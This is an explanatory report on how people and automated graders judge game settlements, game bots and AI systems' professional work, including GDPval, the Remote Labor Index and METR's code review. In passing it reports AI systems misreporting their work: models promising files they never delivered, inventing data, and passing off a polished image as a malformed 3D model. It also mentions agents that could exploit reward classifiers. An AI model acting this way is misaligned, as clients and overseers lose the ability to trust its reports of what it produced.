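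The three researchers labelled the ideas in the comments and grouped them into 15 themes, including navigation, the interiors of buildings and the living conditions of the inhabitants. They identify three main sources of interest: how usable the settlement is, whether it has a coherent theme, and how well it recalls the real world. Judges disliked buildings that hung off a cliff without support, although Minecraft's physics allows them. They also remembered single features, such as windmills and a monorail. One judge found some mossy stone structures so interesting that they dug them up to check for anything hidden underneath. (The paper counts nine judges for 2018. The published averages fit eight judges who each marked the three maps separately, so the ninth may have sent comments but no usable scores.)

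Judges also wrote a great deal about variety. The questions on aesthetics cover both whether the buildings vary enough and whether they look as if they belong together, so Hervé and colleagues aren't quite right to describe variety as absent from the criteria. The comments show how hard it is to judge both at once, since houses can be so similar that they blend into each other or so different that they stop looking like one town. The researchers couldn't find a consistent division between features that should vary and those that should stay the same, because some judges treated as a matter of quality what others saw as a choice of style.

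This is a plausible source of the disagreement in the scores. A judge who wants uniform roofs and one who wants varied roofs will rank entries differently, even if they are equally strict. However, the themes don't show how much each feature affected the marks. Judges had just read the guiding questions, so they may have mentioned food and lighting because they were in the brief. Linking each judge's comments to that judge's marks would be a better test.

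### Comparing marks from different years

*Believable Minecraft Settlements by Means of Decentralised Iterative Planning* (van der Staaij, Prins and colleagues, 2023) describes the generator that won the 2022 competition. It grows a town step by step. Small programs propose roads, houses, farms and a city wall, and each one builds only where its own conditions are met. Every judge ranked the result first, and the jury gave it 6.83 for narrative and 7.08 for aesthetics. Van der Staaij and colleagues argue that an absolute scale allows comparison with all previous entries, and they report the highest marks in the competition's history on all four criteria.

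The comparison with other entries from 2022 is reliable because the same judges scored all of them. Comparing years is harder, partly because the jury changes. Hervé and colleagues count 17 judges over the first three years, with juries of nine, 11 and nine, so at most six people can have served in all three. In *generative design in minecraft competition gdmc judging*, Johnson (2021) describes judging in 2018 and 2019, missing 2020 and returning in 2021.

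The change of jurors is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The 2022 winner scored 3.66 points more than the 2018 winner for narrative and 2.87 more for aesthetics. If judges' personal standards have a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the invented jury, the averages of two separate juries of eight would typically differ by about 1 point. A rise of almost 3 would therefore be surprising, but a lead of half a point over an earlier record would be very weak evidence of improvement.

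However, this calculation assumes that the judges' standards differ independently, and a change that affects all the judges would not average out. Judges who have seen many generators may become harder to impress, in which case the scores would understate the improvement. Some had already complained about seeing the same high-rise buildings after other teams copied them from a 2019 entry.

Judges may also have become more generous with the upper half of the scale. Under the brief, a settlement that scores 7.08 for aesthetics is in the same range as a year's work by planners and architects. The 2022 judges praised the town's appearance and its variety of buildings, but they also mentioned odd furniture, foundations that seemed to float and materials that could have suited the surroundings better. They seem more likely to have compared it with other generated settlements than with a year of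 professional work. A year earlier, Cook had written that he didn't expect to use marks from 5 to 10 for a very long time and wanted finer distinctions between 1 and 3.

The organisers also changed the task. After the first year they added an optional contest for written chronicles, because none of the entries had done much with narrative. The 2022 winner included a chronicle by the town's mayor, and its creators say that written text strongly drove their settlement's narrative. The organisers judge chronicles separately, but a judge who has just read one may find the town itself more evocative. For 2021 the organisers also planned larger maps and maps that already contained small hand-built settlements.

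Cook would probably prefer to rank each year's entries against each other, which doesn't require a stable scale but gives up direct comparison between years. A less drastic change would be to add a few old settlements to each new jury's pile without identifying them. The organisers already publish the finished maps, so they wouldn't need to run the old programs again. If a new jury gave the 2018 winner about 4.4, its marks could reasonably be compared with those from 2018. If it gave 3, standards would have risen by more than a point, and the organisers could correct for that. Some experienced judges would recognise the old entries, so the organisers should also compare the marks of judges who had never seen them.

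## Judging whether a game character behaves like a human

Nobody can prove a jury wrong when it gives a Minecraft town 7 out of 10 for aesthetics. Whether a game character behaves like a human is also a qualitative criterion, but there is a fact to check the answer against, because either a person or a program controlled the character. Researchers can therefore measure raters' accuracy, the share of their answers that are correct, as well as their agreement. (BASALT's raters also said which player seemed more human-like, but many of their pairs contained two programs, so neither answer was correct.)

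### The BotPrize contests

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that an interrogator exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) describes a version of this test for bots, which are game characters controlled by a program. At the first BotPrize contest, in 2008, each judge played ten-minute matches of the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004 against one person and one bot, then rated both on a five-step scale from "not very humanlike bot" to "human". Five judges, five human players and five bots took part, and each judge met every player once. To pass, a player needed the top rating from four of the five judges.

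No bot passed, and the judges mistook a bot for a human in only 5 of 25 encounters. Every human player had a higher average rating than every bot, but only three of the five humans passed. The other two convinced just two judges each. The judges therefore recognised a person as human in 16 to 19 of 25 encounters.

The judges' comments help to explain their mistakes. They could reliably identify a bot when it got stuck on a wall or failed to dodge, but skill and predictability misled them. One judge thought a human player was a bot because the player ran in perfect circles. Some programmers made their bots miss shots on purpose to seem human, and this often worked.

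By 2012 the contest had replaced the scale with a "judging gun", which players used to tag opponents as human or bot during the match. *Adaptive Shooting for Bots in First Person Shooter Games Using Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the winners' humanness ratings as 52.2 per cent for MirrorBot and 51.9 per cent for UT², both above the contest's "humanness barrier" of 50 per cent. The human players averaged 40 per cent, according to UT Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012).

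### When people are rated as machines

Gizmodo's *How did this game bot score higher than humans* objects that the people should have scored 100 per cent, so the judges had failed to recognise human behaviour. The objection is largely right, and it makes the 50 per cent barrier hard to interpret. In a forced choice between a person and a bot, guessing would produce 50 per cent. But a judge who tags players with a gun can tag everyone as a bot, or everyone as human, so guessing need not produce that score. A bot can therefore pass the barrier with 52 per cent and still be easy to tell from people who score 90, or miss it with 40 and be indistinguishable from people who also score 40.

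The gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone:

| Test | People rated human | Bots rated human | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laird and Duchi's earlier test with Quake videos | 89% | 44% | 45 |
| BotPrize 2008 | 64–76% | 20% | 44–56 |
| BotPrize 2012, winning bots only | 40% | 52% | −12 |

Laird and Duchi's raters, whose results Hingston reports, were no better than the 2008 judges at telling people from bots. They recognised a higher share of the people (16 of 18), but they also called 21 of 48 bots human.

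The negative gap in 2012 compares the two best bots with the average person, so it doesn't mean that the bots behaved more like humans than humans did. Some individual people may have scored above 52 per cent. The gap also suggests that the judges relied on cues that the bots displayed more clearly than people did. In 2008, adapting to an opponent had been almost a sure sign of a human. MirrorBot imitated other players, and *MirrorBot*, a paper by its creator, argues that this made the bot seem more human. A person concentrating on winning may react less to an opponent than a bot designed to copy one.

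*AI Evaluation* (2014) notes that the judges were also players, and that there was a prize for the judges who seemed most human. *Assessing believability* (Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues, 2012) argues that taking part distorts the assessment and that an outside observer may often be fairer. But an observer can't test a character, as one of the 2008 judges did by using a way of evading bots that worked only on that map. The judge noticed that human opponents worked out how to counter it.

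### The Navigation Turing Test

A shooting match mixes movement, aim and tactics, so it is hard to tell which of them made a player seem human. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) studied only navigation. They used a modern multiplayer combat game with the fighting disabled, and the character had to reach one of 16 possible goals on a large map.

The researchers compared recordings of people with two agents trained by reinforcement learning. The "symbolic" agent received numbers such as its position and the direction of the goal, and the "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image showing how far away things were. Their rewards encouraged them to reach the goal quickly and stay alive, but not to move in any particular style.

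Sixty raters, recruited through internal mailing lists, each watched ten pairs of videos. Six pairs showed a person and an agent, and the raters had to say which was more likely to be human. The 30 raters who saw the hybrid agent were right 84 per cent of the time, and the 30 who saw the symbolic agent were right 77 per cent of the time. Across the two groups, the majority was right about all twelve pairs, so a group vote was much more reliable than a single rater.

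Devlin and colleagues report no agreement statistic, but their published accuracies imply a minimum, because two raters who are both right must agree when there are only two possible answers. On average, two raters in the hybrid group must have agreed at least 72 per cent of the time, and two in the symbolic group at least 63 per cent. Chance agreement is about 50 per cent, so these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.44 and 0.27. Actual agreement was higher if some pairs were easier to judge than others.

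The other four pairs compared the two agents with each other. Raters judged the hybrid agent more human-like 78 per cent of the time in the first group and 62 per cent in the second. Devlin and colleagues had matched the characteristics of the videos, so they suspect that the other videos raters watched affected their standard for human-likeness. But each group saw only four such pairs, so differences between the particular videos could also have contributed.

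### What the automated classifiers reproduced

Devlin and colleagues wanted a program that could replace raters while an agent is still in training. They trained six classifiers to tell recordings of people from recordings of agents, without using any human judgements. They then compared the classifiers' choices with the raters' majority choice, and the classifiers' rankings of the pairs with the size of each majority.

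| What the classifier received | Person and agent: same choice as majority | Rank correlation | Two agents: same choice as majority | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, one at a time | 85% | 0.36 | 47.5% | −0.24 |
| Positions, in sequence | 85% | 0.17 | 40% | −0.25 |
| Video frames, one at a time | 63% | −0.04 | 22.5% | −0.17 |
| Video frames, in sequence | 77% | 0.22 | 42.5% | −0.06 |
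| Route drawn on a map | 58% | 0.22 | 52.5% | −0.09 |
| Video compressed into one image | 72% | −0.01 | 47.5% | −0.10 |

The 85 per cent doesn't show that a classifier judges the way people do. Because the majority was always right, a classifier could match it just by detecting the agents, even from cues that no rater would notice. The two best classifiers received only the character's position, whereas the raters watched video.

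When both videos showed agents, the classifiers did no better than guessing. This test matters more to a developer, who needs to know which of two imperfect agents seems more human. But only eight pairs were of this kind, and even the correlation of 0.36 on the other twelve could easily be due to chance. Devlin and colleagues advise against using the classifiers as a reward, because an agent could learn to exploit their mistakes.

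*The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) proposes retraining the classifier whenever an improved bot fools it. Retraining would make the classifier harder to exploit, but it would still be learning to detect bots rather than to predict what people find human-like.

### An agent that raters could not pick out

A follow-up study, *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023), repeated both comparisons with 50 crowd workers each. Median accuracy was 83 per cent for both agents, so the original result did not depend on recruiting colleagues as judges.

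They also built a third agent by changing the hybrid one. It lost reward for swinging the camera suddenly, hitting walls or moving slowly, and it could turn by smaller angles. The 92 raters who compared it with people had a median accuracy of 50 per cent. Milani and colleagues count an agent as passing if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the median includes 50 per cent, and only this agent of the three passed.

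The criterion is fairly lenient. Each rater saw only six pairs, so the median can easily be exactly three correct answers. Raters with a true accuracy of 55 per cent should produce the same median and quartiles as raters who guessed at random.

An accuracy of 50 per cent also doesn't prove that the raters were guessing. The published quartiles, 33 and 67 per cent, fit random guessing, but they equally fit raters who chose the person 80 per cent of the time on three pairs and 20 per cent on the other three. Such raters would have clear, shared ideas about human movement that were wrong half the time. Accuracy or agreement for each pair would distinguish between these explanations, but the study reports neither.

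Raters were far more accurate about the symbolic agent than about the new one, but their median certainty rating was 2.17 for both, on a scale from 1 (extremely certain) to 5 (extremely uncertain).

### The cues that raters use

Raters explained each choice in writing, and two annotators analysed a sample of these explanations. They began with a list of labels based on the work of Zuniga, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation*, and revised it until they had six:

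- smoothness of movement
- direction towards a goal
- avoidance of collisions
- response to the environment, such as staying on a path or collecting useful items
- intuition, when the rater couldn't name a specific behaviour
- comparison with the rater's own play.

For the first four, they also noted whether the rater saw more or less of the quality. The annotators' average kappa was 0.84 on an initial sample of 53 explanations. They then divided up 395 explanations from the hybrid and new-agent studies, both coding 99 of them, and their kappa on those 99 was 0.78. The two annotators therefore read the explanations in much the same way, but these figures don't measure whether the raters agreed about who was human.

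Smoothness was the most common cue, accounting for about 40 per cent of the labels for behaviour that raters considered human-like and 49 per cent of those for behaviour they did not. Raters generally described human-like movement as smoother, more purposeful and more responsive to the surroundings, whichever agent they had watched.

Less accurate raters used the same cues but sometimes drew the opposite conclusion from them. They more often took smooth movement as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected a program to move perfectly. That would be a sensible assumption about some agents, but the hybrid agent moved jerkily. Picking the jerkier character as the machine works only until a developer trains the agent to move smoothly, as Milani and colleagues did.

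### Does experience with games help?

Milani and colleagues found no significant relationship between raters' accuracy and their familiarity with this game or action games in general. They suggest that everyone knows what walking looks like, and expect experience to matter more when raters judge the full game.

In all three studies, raters who were more familiar with action games were slightly more accurate, by 3 to 6 percentage points for each step on the familiarity scale. None of these results is significant alone, but combining them gives a p-value of about 0.04. This is a rough calculation made after seeing the results, so it only justifies testing the question with more raters. Devlin and colleagues had also asked about familiarity but did not report how it related to accuracy.

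Very experienced players can rank human movement above that of bots in a more demanding game. *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (2024) had evaluators watch eight rounds of the shooting game Counter-Strike and rank the players by how closely their movement matched what the evaluators expected of humans. Five evaluators held the game's highest rank and four the second highest. People received the best TrueSkill rating, ahead of a bot trained to move like them, a rule-based bot and the game's commercial bot. Novices would need to rank the same rounds to show whether experience made the difference.

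### Which human?

"Like a human" could mean like a beginner who gets lost or like an expert who never misses. Hingston partly settled this by recruiting moderately skilled players and telling everyone so in advance. Within that range of skill, the number of kills seemed unrelated to humanness. The highest-scoring player was a bot that came eighth out of ten for humanness. The navigation recordings came from people who knew the map well, so an agent that explored like a newcomer might seem less human than those people.

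A game character can be compared with a human player or with a person in the real world. Devlin and colleagues asked which video was more likely to be human, while Milani and colleagues asked which character moved more like a human would in the real world. One rater in the second study objected that a jump in the video would badly hurt a real person. Another thought that bumping into a wall was human because players get distracted and look away.

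The annotators checked 53 explanations to see whether the rater had compared the character with a person playing a video game or a person in the real world. Eleven explanations were clearly about playing a video game, two were clearly about the real world, and 40 were unclear. Milani and colleagues suspect that asking raters about their gaming experience beforehand encouraged them to think of a person playing a game. The form may also have encouraged this by telling raters to assume that the human was a competent player who knew the map.

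This ambiguity affects what counts as a correct answer. Researchers know whether a person controlled the character, but that doesn't establish whether it moved like someone in the real world. If a rater rejects the human player's video because nobody could survive the jump, the study counts the answer as wrong, even though it may be a good answer to the printed question. Milani and colleagues recommend asking both questions so that raters see the contrast. Researchers could then mark answers as right or wrong only for the question about who was in control.

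## Professionals grading work done by AI systems

Researchers have no correct answer to check a verdict against when the work is a legal memo or a floor plan, as they do with a game character. But professionals who produce such work often judge each other's, and several research teams have asked them to judge work by AI systems too. Graders for OpenAI's GDPval decide whether an AI system or a professional did the better job. Raters for the Remote Labor Index decide whether a client would accept the AI system's work, so the same work can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

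### Tasks drawn from 44 occupations

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the occupations for *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. In each sector, they selected the occupations with the highest total earnings among those in which at least 60 per cent of tasks were digital, after weighting by factors such as importance and frequency. This gave 44 occupations, including software developers, film editors and social workers.

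Professionals with at least four years' experience (14 on average) then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product the professional supplied. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from 220, five per occupation. These take a professional almost seven hours each on average.

Professionals rated 89 per cent of the requests as well specified, so the difficulty is mostly in specifying the quality of the result, such as whether a presentation looks fit to show a customer. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 per cent of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and relatively self-contained.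 Even a very high score would therefore not mean that an AI system could take over the occupation.

### Comparing unlabelled products

The graders worked in the same occupation as the task's author. Each grader received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled products, ranked the products and explained the ranking in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each of seven models attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 judgements per model. These judgements cover rather few tasks, with only five per occupation, so the results for a single occupation are much less reliable than the overall figures.

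The main score is the share of comparisons in which the AI product won or tied. Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6 per cent. (Patwardhan and colleagues also write that models matched or beat the professionals in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit this figure.)

When ties count as successes, parity with professionals means a score above 50 per cent if graders declare any ties. If they declare a tie in 10 per cent of comparisons and otherwise split evenly, the AI system and the professional each win or tie 55 per cent of the time. With the same share of ties, a system that scores 50 per cent wins 40 comparisons out of 100 and loses 50.

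In updated GDPval results, the top model wins or ties against professionals roughly 74 per cent of the time, so it wins far more often than it loses unless about half of the comparisons were ties. Many newer scores come from GDPval-AA, a separate adaptation whose Elo points rank models against each other, so they can't be compared with the 74 per cent. On the second version of GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the older model would win about 56 per cent of their comparisons. On version 2.1, Artificial Analysis puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, 9 ahead of the next model.

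### Agreement between graders

Patwardhan and colleagues score each judgement as 1 if the AI product was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the professional's was better. For two graders with scores $H_1$ and $H_2$ on the same product,

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - |H_1 - H_2| ,$$

averaged over all pairs of graders. A tie against a preference therefore counts as half an agreement. The graders reached 70.8 per cent. An automated grader based on GPT-5 reached 65.7 per cent with the human graders.

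Patwardhan and colleagues report no agreement figure corrected for chance. They consider kappa and Krippendorff's alpha less directly applicable because the grading scale is ordered, although alpha can be calculated for ordered scales.

Ignoring ties allows a rough estimate of how often graders would agree by chance. GPT-4o won only 12.5 per cent of its comparisons, so two graders who answered at random in those proportions would agree 78 per cent of the time. For Claude Opus 4.1 they would agree about 50 per cent of the time. Chance agreement averages about 59 per cent across the five models whose win rates appear in the paper, which puts the graders' agreement beyond chance at roughly 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is low for people who spent over an hour on each comparison. The low agreement affects a model's overall score, which averages almost 2,000 judgements,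 less than it affects the verdict on any one product.

By the same estimate, agreement exceeds chance by about 12 points for the human graders and only about 7 for the automated grader, so the five-point gap between them is substantial. The automated grader also agreed less with people about work by OpenAI's stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with evidence that models often favour their own answers. They still recommend human experts, and they left 12 of the 220 tasks out of the automated grading because the grader couldn't handle them reliably.

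### Why professionals rejected AI work

Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the graders' written reasons to find out why four of the models lost. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they didn't follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised files they didn't deliver, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly because of formatting. Every model sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

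Each loss received at most one label, so these groups show only the main reason. A grader who rejected a report for its layout may also have found an error in its figures.

Other professionals then reviewed GPT-5 products that had lost. They rated about 29 per cent as bad or worse, including about 3 per cent as catastrophic, for example because the advice could cause physical harm. In 23 per cent of the ratings, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred the AI product. They rated the remaining 48 per cent or so "acceptable but subpar", meaning usable but weaker than the professional's work.

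Adding the 23 per cent to GPT-5's wins would be wrong, because nobody regraded the products that had won, and new graders would presumably have overturned some of those verdicts too.

### Whether a client would accept the work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, including animations, architectural drawings, product designs and video games. The projects took the freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours each, with a median of 11.5. The collection leaves out content writing and related categories because AI systems could already do many of those projects, so AI systems score lower on it than they would on a random sample of freelance work.

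Raters saw the client's brief, the freelancer's product and the AI system's product. They knew which was which, and used the freelancer's version as the reference for what the client had accepted. They then gave the AI product one of three grades:

1. It doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the reference, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the reference, and a reasonable client would accept it.
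3. It meets the conditions for grade 2 and is better overall than the reference.

Three raters decided by majority vote, and grades of 2 and 3 counted as successes. If the freelancer's version had small flaws, raters had to forgive similar flaws in the AI version. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists for each project, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

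The grades are unclear about one common case. A client might well accept a logo slightly worse than the freelancer's, but such a logo doesn't meet the conditions for grade 2, so some raters may have passed such work and others failed it. The share of successes, which Mazeika and colleagues call the automation rate, is therefore a somewhat stricter measure than an acceptance rate.

In October 2025 the best system, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates of 15.8 per cent for Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1 per cent that month. Fable 5's 15.8 per cent represents 38 successes in 240 projects, and a different sample of similar projects could plausibly have produced anything from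 12 to 21 per cent.

Part of the increase may come from more time and better tools. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, professional software and a second agent that criticised each draft, while the computer-use agents of 2025 had one-hour sessions by default.

### High agreement when almost everything fails

Mazeika and colleagues report that two raters agreed on success or failure 94.4 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement reflects careful training, because they had revised the instructions and checked the raters until agreement on a sample reached at least 85 per cent. Much of it reflects how poor the work was. Of the AI products they analysed, 18 per cent had corrupted files and 36 per cent were incomplete, and failures such as an eight-second video when the client ordered eight minutes are easy to judge.

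Lopsided results raise agreement by chance, as in the kappa example with rare failures. Two raters who each passed 2.9 per cent of the products at random would agree 94.4 per cent of the time. The actual raters probably agreed more than chance would predict. They disagreed on 5.6 per cent of the products, so they must have passed an average of at least 2.8 per cent each. If they also both passed another 1.75 per cent, which is the average success rate of the six systems, kappa would be about 0.36. This is close to the estimate for GDPval, although the published agreement figures are almost 24 points apart.

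Raters also compared pairs of AI products, and agreement dropped to 56.9 per cent. They had three possible answers, including a tie, and in most pairs neither product was acceptable, so they had to decide which was closer to acceptable. Two raters chose opposite winners in only 5.9 per cent of cases. If agreement were scored as in GDPval, with half credit when one rater chooses a tie and the other a winner, it would rise to about 75 per cent.

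| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index, success or failure | Remote Labor Index, two AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared products | AI and professional | AI and freelancer | AI and AI |
| Labelled human product | No | Yes | Yes, as a reference |
| Published agreement | 70.8% | 94.4% | 56.9% |
| Agreement with half credit for ties | 70.8% | Not applicable | About 75% |

A reader who compared only the published figures would conclude that freelance projects are either much easier or much harder to judge than GDPval's tasks, depending on which column they used.

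Mazeika and colleagues expect raters to agree less as AI systems improve, because more of the work will be nearly good enough. The Center for AI Safety published no new agreement figure with the July results, though one would be much more informative at a success rate of 15.8 per cent.

### Preference is a different measure from acceptance

A product can lose to a professional's and still be good enough to use, or win even though a client would reject both. GPT-5's win rate was 39 per cent, but in the second look at its losses, the new graders considered about 71 per cent of the losing products at least acceptable. If the winning products were acceptable too, about 82 per cent of GPT-5's work was usable.

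Acceptance is therefore the more lenient question for the same GDPval products. Yet GPT-5 succeeded on only 1.7 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The difference between 39 and 1.7 per cent is probably mostly because the freelance projects take longer and involve far more video, sound and 3D modelling, though the stricter wording of grade 2 may account for some of it.

Patwardhan and colleagues' estimate of the time GPT-5 could save depends on the same distinction. They imagine a professional who lets the model try first, reviews the result and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

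$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H ,$$

where $M$ is the model's time, $R$ the review time, $H$ the time the professional needs alone and $w$ the share of products that the professional keeps. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes, the review 109 minutes and the professional 404 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues use the win rate for $w$, so the professional redoes everything that is worse than a professional's version. The total is then 360 minutes, and the professional works 1.12 times as fast as without the model. If the professional keeps everything usable, $w$ is 0.82, the total falls to 186 minutes and the work goes about 2.2 times as fast.

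The second figure is not necessarily better, because the client gets weaker work in many cases and the formula leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses. But an estimate of what AI saves an employer can double depending on which of the two questions the graders answered.

### Researchers judging an agent's attempt at their own question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used graders who knew the task even better. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data. For each question, the agent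 had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper good enough for a top conference.

An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version using a conference review form. The overall scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personality traits, found the choice of experiments bizarre. Viet Nguyen objected that the other agent had tried a few signals inside the model, failed, and concluded that no such signal could work.

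Two failures are too few to give a good estimate of how often agents fail. An agent that could answer half of all such questions would still have a one in four chance of failing both. The questions also weren't a random sample of AI research, and each paper had only one reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, so a single reviewer's verdict is normally weak evidence about a borderline paper, though these two papers don't seem to have been borderline.

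Two cases can show how an agent fails. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found that the agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use. They handled the engineering almost without help, including hundreds of experiments on rented processors, but responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of trying a new approach. A further run on the second question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had many of the same problems. The failures are therefore less likely to be peculiar to one model, though the evidence still covers only two research questions.

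The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have preferred their own approach. They were also among the co-authors of the study, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. However, the main objections are specific enough for others to check, and automated reviewers also raised several of them, including that the agent had picked its traits by hand. The agent's own review tool never accepted a draft, but it reviewed only bad papers, so nobody can tell whether it would have recognised a good one.

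### Formatting, blinding and time

Formatting affects verdicts. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to inspect its files as images and correct the layout. The black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs disappeared, the share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 per cent, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The researchers also told GPT-5 to check that it had done what was requested, so better layout may not explain the whole gain.

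This doesn't show that the graders were superficial, since a customer would object to black squares too. It would be more worrying if a good layout made graders overlook weak content. Researchers could test for this by giving some graders a plain version of a report and others a polished version, and asking them only about its accuracy. None of these studies did so. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the paper with the lower mark for clarity received the higher overall score, which suggests that the writing didn't determine the overall score, but two papers are too few to establish this.

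In one of the freelance projects, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was malformed and had no textures. A rater has to open the model to notice, which the Center for AI Safety suspects automated judges often fail to do. The Center had adjusted its own automated judge to match human raters on earlier systems, but the judge then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 per cent. The judge still ranked the systems in nearly the right order.

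Blinding in GDPval was incomplete. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but kept the style, and they acknowledge that graders may have recognised some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders who recognised AI work could mark it down because they dislike AI, or overrate competent work because they expected little. The researchers could have asked graders to guess which work came from a person, as in the studies of game characters, and then compared the verdicts of those who guessed correctly with those of the rest.

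Raters in the Remote Labor Index need to know which product is the reference, but the researchers could have hired a second freelancer for some projects and mixed that person's work with the AI products. Without this comparison, nobody knows how often human work would pass. The automation rate treats the original freelancer's work as the standard, and another competent freelancer might fail to match it on many projects. Fable 5's rate of 15.8 per cent would be much closer to human performance if second freelancers passed 60 per cent of the time than if they passed 95 per cent of the time.

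Time limits may also affect the results. Raters had up to 20 minutes for a freelance project and took 11.4 on average, less than 1 per cent of the time the freelancer had needed. GDPval's graders took 109 minutes the first time they judged a task, or 27 per cent of the time the professional had taken. Raters of freelance work could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw, which is sensible for a corrupted file, but a good product takes longer to judge because the rater has to keep looking for flaws.

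A rater in a hurry is more likely to miss a fault than to invent one, so the time limit should produce too many passes. Mazeika and colleagues therefore checked every pass themselves. They checked only 50 of the negative verdicts and found no mistakes, which is still consistent with an error rate as high as 5.8 per cent. At that rate, a system with a published score of 2.5 per cent would have succeeded on about 8 per cent of the projects.

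Checking every pass was manageable when there were only a few, but it takes far more work with 38 for a single model, and the faults are harder to find. Giving some raters 20 minutes and others two hours for the same projects would show how many of those faults raters miss because of the time limit.

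## Code that passes tests and code that maintainers would accept

Programmers routinely check whether code is correct by running tests, which are short programs that call the new code and check the result. Nobody can check a legal memo this way. In an open-source project, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, also reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the main version. Passing the tests is a quantitative criterion, while the maintainer's decision is an overall judgement that also covers qualities such as readability. Researchers can apply both to the same changes and see how often they differ.

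SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, grades them by tests alone. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The agent receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, then writes a change. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the change must then pass two sets of tests. One checks that the problem is gone, and the other checks that features that worked before still work.

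### A first comparison on 18 tasks

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, took 15 of the tasks from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a testing tool. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. They had written tests for the tasks, which the agent couldn't see.

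The agent passed all of a task's tests in 38 per cent of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR excluded several attempts in which the agent had found the human solution online. Its staff reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks for five kinds of problem. Four of the 15 attempts had passed all the tests, but none produced code that was ready to merge.

| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
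|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other weaknesses, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

One of the agent's changes added a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. It did the same job as the human version, but the agent had rewritten something the library already contained, added unnecessary checks and failed to provide adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix this in 15 minutes. The average for the four changes that passed the tests was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a task.

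The reviewers accepted none of the 15 changes, but only the four that passed the tests can show whether tests are too lenient. If reviewers would accept half of all such changes, they would still reject four in a row one time in 16. The reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects, knew that an agent had written everything, and didn't apply the same checklist to any human-written changes. A commenter on *METR Research Update*, a copy of the study on the forum LessWrong, asked for a repeat with a newer model, objecting that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users wanted.

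### Maintainers review solutions from SWE-bench

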